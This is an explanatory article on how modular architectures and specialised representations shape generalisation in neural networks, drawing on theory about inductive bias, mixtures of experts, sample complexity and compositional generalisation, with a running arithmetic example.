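# How Modules and Specialised Representations Shape What Learning Systems Learn

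## Two ways to constrain a learner: separate modules and specialised representations

A learning system, such as an artificial neural network, acquires a skill from examples. Training changes a network's many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, in small steps until its outputs match the answers in a training set. Its designers, however, care mostly about generalisation, which is how well it handles cases outside that set. They can influence generalisation by giving the system structure. One option is to divide the work among modules. Each module has its own parameters, handles some of the inputs or subproblems, and interacts only sparsely with the rest. Another option is to specialise the system's internal representations, the form in which it encodes its inputs, so that some relations become easy to learn and others hard.

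Using separate modules or specialised representations affects what a system learns and how well it performs on new cases. Both choices also affect the scope of its knowledge, meaning which inputs and tasks the knowledge applies to and which parts of the system can use it. A small arithmetic task illustrates these effects. The learner receives two whole numbers from 1 to 10 and a code for "add" or "multiply", and must return the sum or the product. There are 200 problems, and every answer lies between 1 and 100.

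### Why examples alone do not settle the answer

Suppose the training set holds 150 of the 200 problems. A person who looked through them would quickly guess the other 50 answers, but the examples alone don't determine those answers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by counting the functions that fit the examples. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has observed m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with everything observed. In the arithmetic task that is 100⁵⁰ functions, or a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. On any unseen problem, such as 6 times 7, these functions are split evenly among the possible outputs, so one in a hundred gives 42, one in a hundred gives 41, and one in a hundred gives 3.

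A learner that treated all of these functions as equally plausible would therefore assign the same one-in-a-hundred chance to every answer. More examples would leave fewer unseen problems but would not improve the odds on the rest. To do better, the learner needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits its training data equally well. The bias may be an explicit assumption, or it may come from the network's layout, the training procedure or the encoding of the inputs.

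Preferring the simpler rule is the most familiar bias, but simplicity is hard to pin down. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns its input unchanged, and so gives 0 for 0. The formula x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with the remainder taken after division by 19, fits the same three observations but gives 9 for 0. Each rule belongs to a family of just 361 functions, so a general policy of choosing from small families does not favour either, even though the formula seems contrived. Measuring simplicity by the length of a rule's description does not settle which rule is simpler, because the length depends on the language of the description, and a specialised representation works largely by changing that language.

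### One module per operation

A monolithic network, whose parameters form a single pool, would adjust the same weights for every arithmetic problem. After an error on "8 times 4", training changes the weights to bring the output closer to 32. Unless the network has already learned to treat the codes for "times" and "plus" differently, this change also raises its output for "8 plus 4", where the right answer is 12, and training on the next sum moves the weights back. This is called interference. A large enough network can eventually use the code to keep the operations separate, so interference need not prevent learning, but it can slow it.

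The modular alternative gives each operation its own module, and the code selects which one to use. An error on a multiplication problem then changes only the multiplication module. Salatiello (2026) notes in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a review of modular designs in AI and neuroscience, that parameters trained only on their own task avoid interference by construction.

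The drawback is that the two modules share nothing. Addition and multiplication both give the same answer when the numbers are swapped, but the multiplication module has to learn this from its own examples even if the addition module has already learned it. Each module also has fewer examples to learn from, 75 if the 150 training problems divide evenly.

Structural modularity is the division of a network's connections or parameters into separate parts, regardless of what those parts come to do. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a part performs one distinct job. A fixed rule that sends sums to one module and products to the other guarantees both. If the system has to learn which module to use, it might instead send small numbers to one and large numbers to the other, or settle on a haphazard mixture. Salatiello reports that modules often fail to specialise when the structure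 of the task is unknown. A monolithic network, meanwhile, may develop a group of units that matters only for products, even without built-in modules.

### Numbers as logarithms

A specialised representation makes some distinctions or relations explicit and leaves others implicit or discards them. Suppose the designer replaces each number with its base-2 logarithm, the exponent to which 2 must be raised to give that number. Then 8 becomes 3, because 2³ is 8, and 4 becomes 2. Multiplying 8 by 4 becomes adding 3 and 2, which gives 5, the code for 32. A learner that can only add its two inputs will get every product right, including products that were not in its training data.

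Addition, however, becomes harder. If p and q are the codes of two numbers, the code of their sum is p + log₂(1 + 2^(q−p)). For 8 and 4 this is about 3.585, the code for 12. The learner has to approximate this curved function instead of just adding its inputs, which may take more examples or a more flexible network. Addition is still possible because different positive numbers have different codes, so the encoding loses no information.

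Zero and the negative numbers have no code, because no power of 2 equals them, so no amount of training on the codes could teach the learner that 8 times 0 is 0. The encoding makes products explicit, leaves sums implicit and excludes some inputs. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, it is a description language in which multiplication has a shorter description than addition.

The arithmetic task also contains a milder specialisation. Its input is a factorised representation, with separate components for the first number, the second number and the operation. If the designer had instead given each of the 200 problems an arbitrary serial number, the input would not show that "7 plus 3" and "7 plus 4" share a first number and an operation.

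### Kinds of generalisation

Whether modules or a special encoding help depends on what sort of new case the learner faces. Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, distinguishes between tests drawn from the same distribution as the training data and tests drawn from a different one. If "6 times 7" was left out of the training set only by chance, it is an in-distribution test, whereas "40 times 70" is out-of-distribution because it lies outside the training range.

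Compositional generalisation, which Li calls systematic, is correct performance on new combinations of familiar parts. Li's example is a model that trains on blue rectangles and green triangles and then has to recognise a blue triangle. In the arithmetic task, the learner might see the number 7 only in sums, and multiplication only with other numbers, and then have to answer "7 times 3". Li counts such tests as out-of-distribution too, because the combination could not appear in training, even though each part did. A good score on problems like "6 times 7" is therefore weak evidence of how well the learner would do on either of the other tests.

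With logarithmic codes, a learner that simply adds its inputs passes all three tests for products. Passing them for sums is not guaranteed, because a network using the same codes has to learn a curved function. It may fit that function closely for numbers up to 10 but depart from it at 40, where no training example constrained it.

Separate modules have a more mixed effect. They remove interference within the training range but do not by themselves extend it. They can even make "7 times 3" harder, because the multiplication module has never received a 7 and cannot use what the addition module learned about it. If numbers are represented as magnitudes, the multiplication module may still find a reasonable answer between those for 6 and 8, but if they are arbitrary symbols, it has no basis for an answer.

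The modules are better suited to new combinations of operations. Given "multiply 8 by 4, then add 1", a system can pass the output of one module to the other, provided that the second module can use it in that form. If the multiplication module works in base-2 logarithms, it returns 5 for 32. An addition module that works in ordinary numbers would then add 1 to 5 instead of 32, unless a person or some part of the system converted the output first.

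### Origins in cognitive science

The modern debate about modules began with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, which Robbins and Drayson revised in 2025, lists nine features that Fodor associated with mental modules, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed neural basis. The two that matter most here are domain specificity and informational encapsulation. A domain-specific module handles only a certain class of inputs, and an encapsulated one works without using information held elsewhere in the mind. The Müller-Lyer illusion is an example of encapsulation, because the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal even to a viewer who has measured them. Fodor applied this account to perception and language, and argued that general reasoning is not modular.

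Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later extended the idea of modules to the whole mind, using a looser definition. *Modularity in Cognition*, a review of the resulting dispute, argues that critics had failed to engage with the wider thesis's central idea, which was functional specialisation rather than Fodor's full list of properties. Much of the disagreement therefore depended on this distinction, which also matters for neural networks.

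Others doubted that the mind divides in this way. On domain-general accounts, mental activity spreads across the brain or depends on mechanisms that serve many kinds of problem. In 1998 the developmental psychologist Karmiloff-Smith set out a neuroconstructivist position between the two. She accepted that infants start with some innate biases, but argued that these are at first only "domain-relevant", or better suited to some inputs than to others. They gradually become domain-specific through development and experience, a process she called modularization. On this account, modules are partly a product of learning, and the timing and content of experience help to determine which ones form.

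### The mixture of experts

Engineers took up a related question in the early 1990s: could a network learn how to divide a task while it was learning the task itself? Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed a system of several small networks, or experts, together with a gating network that decides how far to rely on each. The gating network is now usually called a router. For an input x, the output y of such a mixture of experts is

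y = g₁(x)·E₁(x) + g₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. The router first computes a score sᵢ for each expert and then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Whether experts specialise depends largely on how training assigns error among them. Earlier designs compared the correct answer with the experts' blended output, so each expert learned to cancel the error the others had left, and many experts contributed to every case. Jacobs and colleagues changed the error measure so that each expert had to produce the whole answer by itself. An expert gained responsibility for a case if it did better than the weighted average and lost responsibility if it did worse. Small early differences between experts could then grow into a division of labour.

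They tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, using 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the data, while monolithic networks with roughly as many parameters needed between 2,200 and 2,400. All of the systems classified 90% of the test cases correctly, so in this experiment the modules made learning faster but did not change how well the systems generalised.

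A companion paper, Jacobs and Jordan's *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, is closer to the arithmetic example. They showed a system one of nine objects at one of nine positions, with a code indicating whether to identify the object or its position. The router received only the code. The three experts differed in size. In every simulation, the smallest learned the "where" task, which was simple enough for it, and a larger one learned the "what" task. Competition matched the experts to the tasks, but the code made this considerably easier by identifying the task.

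Large language models now use mixtures of experts as layers inside a larger network, mainly to save computation. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the router selects only the one or few experts with the highest weights, so the model can hold many more parameters than it uses at any one step.

This arrangement can leave most experts almost unused. In the 1991 vowel experiments of Jacobs and colleagues, all but two or three experts ended up with weights of practically zero. That did no harm to a small system, but in a large one it wastes most of the parameters. Once an expert falls behind, it receives few inputs, so it has little opportunity to improve.

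Load balancing counteracts this by adding a penalty to the training error for using the experts unevenly. A common version multiplies each expert's share of the inputs by the average weight the router gives it, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by the number of experts. With two experts, the result is 1 if the load is even and 2 if one expert receives all the inputs and all the weight.

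The penalty evens out use, but it does not make the division meaningful. Suppose that nine in ten arithmetic problems are sums and the rest are products. With two experts, an even load would require the router to send four-ninths of the sums to the same expert as the products, when the designer would want sums and products kept apart. Designers therefore have to weigh the risk of idle experts against the risk of forcing a division that does not fit the problems.

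### Does the no-free-lunch theorem favour modules?

Advocates of modular systems sometimes appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which are general results about inductive bias. The mathematician David Wolpert proved the first of them in the 1990s. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) summarises them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. For supervised learning, performance means accuracy on cases outside the training set.

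Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal that differ in temperature, colour and smell, which makes eight kinds of bowl. After someone has tasted six, there are four possibilities for which of the last two are tasty. Any prediction about those two is right about both bowls in one of these possibilities, right about only one bowl in two of them, and wrong about both in the fourth. Similarly, in the arithmetic task, a learner that returned true sums and products would do no better on unseen problems than one that always answered 17, if their scores were averaged over every possible table of answers.

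Salatiello uses this theorem to argue for modules. No single inductive bias can produce a universal problem solver, so good biases have to be specific to problems. Salatiello concludes that researchers should build problem-specific modules that work together, instead of looking for monolithic architectures with good biases.

This argument has two difficulties. One is that it averages uniformly over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that giving every problem equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past cases then carry no information about new ones. We can infer little about the actual world from the fact that all algorithms are equal under that assumption.

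Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, make the point more precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a set of data. A very short program can produce a table of sums and products, but almost every table in the theorem's average needs a program about as long as the table itself. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of random bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a general bias towards compressible patterns, which suits them to many kinds of problem.

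As evidence, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on the results. The networks performed well, although the "images" had no spatial structure. This suggests that a bias designed for one domain can be useful far beyond it, but it doesn't show that a purpose-built model would do no better. They go further and conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about inductive bias.

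Wolpert would not accept that conclusion. Knowing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to identify which algorithm suits them, and a similar theorem holds for an average over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this theorem still relies on an unexplained uniform average, now over distributions rather than problems. They defend the more modest claim that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This claim requires no average, and it seems to be the part of the result that a designer can use. It supports Salatiello's premise that no bias suits every problem, but it gives no particular reason to choose modules.

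The other difficulty would remain even if the uniform average were appropriate. A router and its modules together turn training data into predictions, so they form one learning algorithm. Wolpert makes the same point about a scientist who tests several algorithms on the available data and keeps the best. The whole procedure is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on dividing difficult problems among several solvers, gives a version of the theorem that applies directly to decomposition. Averaged uniformly over problems, dividing the work brings no advantage unless the division matches the structure of the problems.

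A system also cannot avoid this limit by learning the right division from past tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues show that their counting argument still applies when each "example" is an entire earlier problem, so experience with old tasks cannot justify a bias for new ones without some further bias. A modular system therefore faces the same limit as a monolithic one, but part of its bias lies in the router and the boundaries between modules.

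A designer needs knowledge of the task to justify using modules. In the arithmetic example, the designer knows that the two operations require different functions and that the code reliably indicates which one applies. Without the code, a router that received only 8 and 4 could not determine whether the answer should be 12 or 32, however good its modules were. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the designer's assumptions, and that learning theory can justify such algorithms only relative to the model. Modules and logarithmic codes are both such assumptions, and a designer can defend either by showing that it fits the problems the system will meet.

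## Theory: how dividing a problem changes the number of examples needed

When a designer knows how a task divides and builds that division into a learner, the learner needs fewer examples. Suppose an input has six components, each with ten distinguishable values. There are 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible inputs, and a learner that assumes nothing about how their answers are related needs an example of every one. Now suppose the answer is the sum of three parts, each of which depends on only two of the components. If a separate module learns each part and receives only those two components, each module has 100 possible inputs, for a total of 300.

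The learner observes only the sum, not the separate parts, so it takes one input as a baseline and varies one pair of components at a time. Each pair has 99 other settings, so 1 + 3 × 99 = 298 well-chosen examples determine all one million answers. With two more components and a fourth module, the learner would need 397 examples, while the full table would grow to 100 million entries. Sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, therefore rises far more slowly for the modular learner.

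### Measuring an inductive bias in bits

The 298 examples are enough only because the learner already knows that the answer is a sum and which components belong together. Boopathy (2022), in *Towards More Generalizable Neural Networks via Modularity*, proposed measuring this kind of prior knowledge as information. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, then gave a formal definition. They start with a very large set of candidate functions and keep those that fit the training data. The information that an inductive bias must supply is

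I = −log₂(the share of those functions that also generalise)

In the arithmetic task of the previous section, only one in 100⁵⁰ of the functions that fit the training examples gets all 50 unseen problems right, so the bias must supply about 332 bits. Each further training example reduces this by 6.6 bits. If up to five mistakes on the 50 problems are acceptable, the bias needs to supply only about 278 bits.

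The same calculation applies to the six-component task. Suppose every answer is a single digit and the modules' outputs add like hours on a ten-hour clock, so 7 plus 5 gives 2. Specifying the whole table takes about 3.32 million bits. The 298 examples provide about 990 of those bits, and knowing how the task divides into modules provides the rest.

Nobody can count the candidate functions for a realistic task, so Boopathy, Liu and colleagues estimate the share from a few properties of the data. The most important is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the inputs vary. The required information grows exponentially with this number, but only polynomially with the amount of detail in each dimension. They estimate that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, requires about 10⁴¹ bits, while a task with simple handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset requires about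 10¹⁴⁵ bits. The Omniglot estimate is higher because the learner has to distinguish 20 characters after seeing one example of each, so its input is a set of images and has many more dimensions than a single photograph.

These figures are rough. The candidate set contains every function whose output fluctuates more slowly than a chosen cutoff, and that choice strongly affects the result. An architecture's contribution is inferred from its test performance, so the measure cannot predict which architecture will do well. On ImageNet, the estimated contribution is 2.06 × 10⁴¹ bits for a linear classifier and 2.46 × 10⁴¹ bits for a large vision transformer, a far more capable model. The exponential dependence on dimension is more useful to a designer, because modules with narrow inputs can reduce the number of dimensions each part of the system has to handle.

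### A theorem for modules that match the task

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for the error of monolithic and modular learners. It models a network as a linear function of its parameters. Real networks are not linear, but the simplification allows exact results, and earlier theory had used it to predict how some nonlinear networks generalise.

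In the model, an input x consisting of m numbers produces an endless list of fixed features, φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. The correct answer is a weighted sum of all of them:

y(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + w₃φ₃(x) + …

The learner has p parameters, which are its own weights for the first p features, and it cannot use the others. Training chooses the weights that best fit n examples, and takes the smallest such weights if several choices fit equally well. For a single output and at least p + 2 examples, the expected test error simplifies to

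error = T × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here T is the part of the target that depends on features the learner cannot use. The fraction approaches 1 as the number of examples grows, so more data can reduce the error to T but not below it. Reducing T requires more parameters, which take more examples to set.

The input dimension m enters through T:

T = c × (p + 1)^(−1/Ωᵐ)

where c is the total variance of the target and Ω is a constant greater than 1. Under this formula, the target has roughly Ω²ᵐ free parameters of its own. Boopathy and colleagues estimated Ω at 1.57 from their experiments, so each added dimension multiplies that number by about 2.5. For a learner with 1,000 parameters, T is 6% of the target's variance when the input has two dimensions and 83% when it has eight. They conclude that a monolithic learner's sample complexity grows exponentially with m.

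For the modular case, they assume that the target is a scaled sum of k functions:

y(x) = (1/√k) × [y₁(U₁ᵀx) + y₂(U₂ᵀx) + … + yₖ(Uₖᵀx)]

Each U is a projection that reduces the m inputs to b numbers, where b is smaller than m. If b is 2, for example, it might pick out two of the inputs or form two weighted sums of them. The factor 1/√k keeps the typical size of the answer the same however many functions are added together. The learner has the same form, with one module for each function in the sum, and it adjusts both the modules and their projections.

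Each function in the sum now depends on b numbers, so b replaces m in the formula for T. With 1,000 parameters and b = 2, T is 6% of the variance of this part of the target, whether the full input has six dimensions or sixty. As long as there are more examples than parameters, the test error does not depend on m, and Boopathy and colleagues describe the sample complexity as independent of dimension.

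However, the proof assumes that p is greater than m × b, because the learner needs parameters for its projections, and the result requires n to be greater than p. The number of examples must therefore exceed m × b, which is 120 for sixty dimensions and two-dimensional modules. This minimum grows in proportion to m, as in the six-component illustration, which is still negligible compared with exponential growth.

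### What the theorem assumes

The target must be additive, each module's input must be narrow, and the learner's form must match the target's. Multiplication shows how much depends on the choice of projection. Suppose that one module receives x, another receives y, and the system adds their outputs. It cannot compute x × y, because raising x from 1 to 2 would have to add the same amount for every y, whereas the product rises by 1 when y is 1 and by 10 when y is 10. But if one module receives x + y and the other receives x − y, the system can use the identity

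x × y = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

For 8 and 4 this gives 144/4 − 16/4 = 32. Each module now only has to square its input and scale the result. Both systems have two modules with one-dimensional inputs, but only the second matches the task.

Many familiar modular systems do not meet the assumption of narrow inputs. In the mixture of experts described earlier, every expert receives the whole input, so b equals m and the theorem does not guarantee any reduction in the number of examples needed. The same is true of separate modules for addition and multiplication if each receives both numbers. Such modules may still reduce interference, which this theorem does not address.

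Matched modules also seem to suit a somewhat wider family of targets. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes experiments in which the network had to apply a further function to the sum, as in χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]. For a Gaussian target, the modules learned the required quadratic inner functions. Networks with this structure generalised far outside the training range.

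The comparison with monolithic learners also has a gap. The exponential formula describes a general function of m numbers, and its form was chosen to agree with earlier results on regression. It does not prove that a monolithic network will fail to exploit an additive target. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which Boopathy and colleagues trained ordinary fully connected networks on additive targets. The exponential formula captured the main trends in the networks' errors, including the lack of any clear effect from the number of functions in the sum. These networks, which had at most seven layers, apparently gained little from the additive structure.

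### Helping modules find their inputs

The linear model assumes that training reaches the best solution and so finds the right projections. In a real modular network, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, can settle on a poor solution, and some modules may go almost unused. Boopathy and colleagues therefore developed a learning rule that chooses a starting projection for each module before ordinary training begins.

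The rule relies on the fact that a wrong projection makes the data harder to fit. Suppose that the answer depends only on the first component of the input. Two examples may have nearly the same second component but very different answers. A module that received only the second component would need a very steep function to fit both, and steep functions require large weights. The rule searches for the projection that allows the smallest weights to fit the data, by minimising

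yᵀK⁻¹y

where y is the list of training answers and K is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is after projection. It repeats the search from a different random start for each module. Ordinary training then adjusts all the parameters, including the projections. The designer still has to supply a similarity measure suited to the general form of the task.

The first test of the rule used sine-wave regression. The target was a sum of as many functions as the input had dimensions, each made of sine waves along one random direction in the input space. Modules that started from the rule's projections needed fewer examples to reach a set error than a monolithic network or modules with random starting projections. The randomly started modules did worse than the monolithic network, even though their architecture suited the task. The directions learned with the rule also resembled the true ones.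 In a separate test, a network with the true directions built in did only slightly better on high-dimensional inputs than one that used the rule.

Ordinary modules did beat the monolithic network in some experiments. They were clearly better on a nonlinear version of the sine task, in which each function depended on the distance between the input and a particular point. They were also better on Compositional CIFAR-10, in which the network has to classify every photograph in a row of small photographs. The training set contained a million such rows. The table gives results for the nonlinear task and for rows of six photographs, with accuracy averaged over the photographs in a row.

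| Network | Nonlinear sine task, test error | Unseen combinations of classes, accuracy | Heavy noise in training images, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.30 | 42.6% | 31.8% |
| Modules, ordinary training | 0.56 | 45.3% | 34.7% |
| Modules, learning rule | 0.39 | 49.9% | 34.7% |

In the photograph experiments, all the modules shared the same weights after the projection step, because the task is the same at each position. A module could therefore apply what it had learned from the first photograph to the sixth. The monolithic network did not share weights in this way, so its lower score may reflect the lack of reuse as well as the lack of division. Comparing the two modular networks avoids this problem, because both shared weights. That comparison suggests that better starting projections added about 4.6 percentage points on unseen combinations, an advantage that disappeared under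 heavy noise.

Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that their modular networks still needed more examples as the dimension rose, contrary to the theorem, and attribute this to the difficulty of training. The theorem thus describes what matched modules could achieve if training found the right projections, and finding them also requires data.

### When a module learns only its own part

A module can also fail to specialise because its inputs or outputs contain something unrelated to its task. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) analysed this problem in linear networks, whose learning they could describe exactly. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned by gradient descent from small random weights.

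The simplest example has eight objects, each large or small, square or circular, and red or blue. The input describes these three features and includes a marker unique to each object, like a serial number. The network has to output both a series of left or right turns, which depends only on the features, and a memorised routine that is different for every object.

A learner that predicted the turns from the features alone would need only three examples, provided that no description was a linear combination of the others. Three objects chosen at random meet this condition 57% of the time, and four include three that meet it 91% of the time. The memorised routines require all eight objects. Predicting the turns is a rank-3 problem within a rank-8 dataset. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalisation as finding such a lower-rank part and learning it separately from the rest.

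A monolithic linear network provably never does this fully for any dataset in the family studied. Gradient descent picks up the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs, which here involve the features and the markers together. For the eight objects with one marker each, the model implies that a fully trained network takes eight-ninths of its signal for a turn from the features and one-ninth from the marker. A new object has an unfamiliar marker, so that one-ninth would be missing. However, the definition is strict, and a network that takes even one-ninth of its signal from the marker counts as unsystematic, though it might still turn the right way.

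Jarvis and colleagues then divided the hidden layer into modules. When one module produced the turns and another the routines, but both received the whole input, the routines no longer affected what the module for turns learned. However, that module still received and used the markers. Only a complete partition, in which the module for turns received only the features, prevented this. When that module also had to produce even some of the routines, the network behaved like the monolithic one again.

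In the successful case, the designer had already removed the misleading information. The result therefore gives a condition for specialisation but no way to meet it when the right partition is unknown. Jarvis and colleagues describe how the same problem could arise with photographs. If many of the red objects shown to a "red" module were cars with a Ferrari logo, the module might learn to rely on the logo and then fail to find a red ball.

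In another experiment, a nonlinear network received images of three handwritten digits side by side and had to name each digit separately and also assign the whole image to one of 1,000 classes, from 0 to 999. In a monolithic network, learning the 1,000 classes interfered with learning the digits. When the network was split into two streams, each with half the filters, the digit stream reached almost zero error on both training and test images. Both streams received the full image, so only the outputs were divided. This may have been enough because, unlike the eight objects, the images had no separate marker for each number.

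### Which training tasks reveal the modules

If the designer does not know the division, a learner might still recover it by comparing many related tasks. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out when this is possible. In their set-up, a "teacher" network generates the tasks and a "student" network learns from them. The teacher has M modules, each a table of weights Θ, and builds the first layer of a network for each task by mixing a few of them:

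W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Most of the z values are zero in any one task. The student has the same kind of architecture, called a hypernetwork because it generates the weights of another network. It receives inputs and correct outputs for each task but not the mixture that produced the outputs, so it has to learn its own modules and infer its own mixing values.

Schug and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every other mixture of modules. Every module must appear in at least one training task (compositional support), and the tasks must link all the modules, so that no group of them appears only in isolation from the rest (connected support). The student must also have the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher. A student with one module per training task could memorise each task separately without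 learning what the tasks share.

They explain the need for links with the example of a teacher that has six modules. The student trains on tasks that combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. These tasks cover every module, but the student is likely to fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so the student may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with the units in another. Adding module 1 to module 6 would then combine weights that belong to different units. Training on one more combination, modules 3 and 4, forces the two groups into a common order, and the student can then solve any mixture of the six. Modules can each be correct and still be incompatible if training never required them to work together, as with the earlier multiplication module that returned logarithms.

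Three randomly chosen mixtures are enough for each pair of modules that appears in training, so six modules covered by five linked pairs need 15 tasks. By the same count, 20 modules need 57 tasks, although there are more than a million ways to choose which of them are active. The number of tasks grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

Recovering the modules in this sense does not guarantee functional specialisation. The theorem identifies them only up to a linear transformation, so each student module may be a blend of several teacher modules. Suitable mixing values can undo the blending, so the student gives correct answers even if none of its modules performs a single distinct job. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) sets a stricter standard for language models, giving sufficient conditions for training to recover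 separate reasoning skills, and the mechanisms that route information between them, up to a relabelling of the parts.

Schug and colleagues also trained students on limited data. Hypernetworks reached high accuracy on module combinations absent from training, while two monolithic methods, which adapt a shared network to each new task, did not. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) later reported that standard networks can also succeed when they are larger and trained on more data, if training covers enough of the task space. The hypernetworks' advantage depended on the conditions in the theorem. When one module never appeared in training, their accuracy on combinations that included it fell below that of the monolithic methods. They also did poorly when each training task used only one module, because such tasks never link one module to another.

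The condition on the student's size was less strict than the theorem implies, and some extra capacity made training easier. But when modules were either fully on or fully off, the student recovered them noticeably less well once it had more than eight times as many hidden units as the teacher or more than twice as many modules. When modules were mixed in continuously varying amounts, extra capacity did no apparent harm. The student also had a weakness that the theorem does not cover. Its accuracy fell when a test task combined more modules than any training task had, even though it had recovered the modules themselves.

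The theorem limits the number of tasks but assumes unlimited examples of each. In the experiments with limited data, the number of examples needed appeared to scale poorly with the number of modules in the teacher. Schug and colleagues also cannot guarantee that gradient descent will find the modular solution, even when the training tasks meet every condition and that solution fits them perfectly.

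## Theory: what a representation must look like to support new combinations

Dividing a problem among modules can reduce the number of examples a learner needs, and so can a well-chosen representation. If a vision network encodes shape and colour suitably, a very simple classifier trained on only a few combinations of the two can recognise the others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) assumes a system that already succeeds on new combinations and derives the form that its representation must take.

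### Three requirements for a simple classifier

An encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of d numbers that marks a point in a d-dimensional space. A linear readout then scores each concept by multiplying those numbers by weights and adding the results. For a concept with two values, such as red and blue, the readout amounts to a flat boundary with red on one side and blue on the other. Uselis and colleagues study only linear readouts, because a more powerful one could memorise the combinations and make almost any encoder look good.

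With k concepts of n values each, the concept space contains nᵏ combinations. Two shapes and two colours give four, and ten two-valued concepts give 1,024. The theory covers two rules for choosing which combinations appear in training. The first uses an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in one concept. The second allows any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of the concept space when each concept has two values.

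Uselis and colleagues then set three requirements. Divisibility means that the readout assigns some region of the space to every combination, such as "blue" and "circle". Transferability means that a readout trained on any permitted training set classifies every combination correctly. Stability means that readouts trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

They prove that, for two-valued concepts and a readout trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, these requirements force the embedding z of every combination to be a sum with one part per concept:

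z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

Here u₁ depends only on the value of the first concept, u₂ only on the value of the second, and so on. Changing a concept therefore moves the embedding by the same distance in the same direction, whatever else the image contains. The directions for different concepts must also be orthogonal (at right angles).

### Four points, three of them in training

The smallest example has two shapes and two colours. The table places their four combinations in a two-dimensional space in two ways. In both arrangements, each combination's position is the sum of a shape part and a colour part, but the shape and colour directions are at right angles only in the first.

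| Combination | Orthogonal arrangement | Slanted arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue square | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| Blue circle | (4, 4) | (1, 4) |

Suppose the blue circle is missing from the training set. When a flat boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent tends towards the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. In the orthogonal arrangement, the only blue example is at (4, 0) and the nearest red one is at (0, 0), so the colour boundary is the vertical line x = 2. The blue circle has x = 4 and falls on the blue side. By the same reasoning, the shape boundary is y = 2, so the readout also classifies the new image as a circle.

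In the slanted arrangement, the red square is still the nearest red example to the blue square, so the colour boundary is again x = 2. But the blue circle now has x = 1, so the readout classifies it as red. The line 4x + 3y = 8 would separate the colours perfectly, but training on the other three examples doesn't produce it. If the red circle is left out instead, training produces exactly that line, and the readout classifies the red circle correctly. Whether these embeddings support a new combination therefore depends on which combination was left out of training.

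With a milder slant, such as circles at (−1, 4) and (3, 4), a readout trained on any three of the points would classify the fourth correctly, but its boundary and probabilities would still depend on which three were used. Transferability alone therefore allows some departure from right angles, and the condition becomes exact only when stability is also required.

The general proof also works by changing the training set. When the red square is the anchor, the blue square is the only blue example, so it must be among the points closest to the colour boundary. With other anchors, other combinations are among the closest points. Stability requires the boundary to stay fixed, so every combination must lie at the same distance from it. Uselis and colleagues then show that the shortest path between the red and blue groups joins two combinations that differ only in colour. Changing the colour therefore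 always moves the representation by the same step, at right angles to the colour boundary. Changing the shape doesn't alter the distance to that boundary, so it must move the representation parallel to the boundary.

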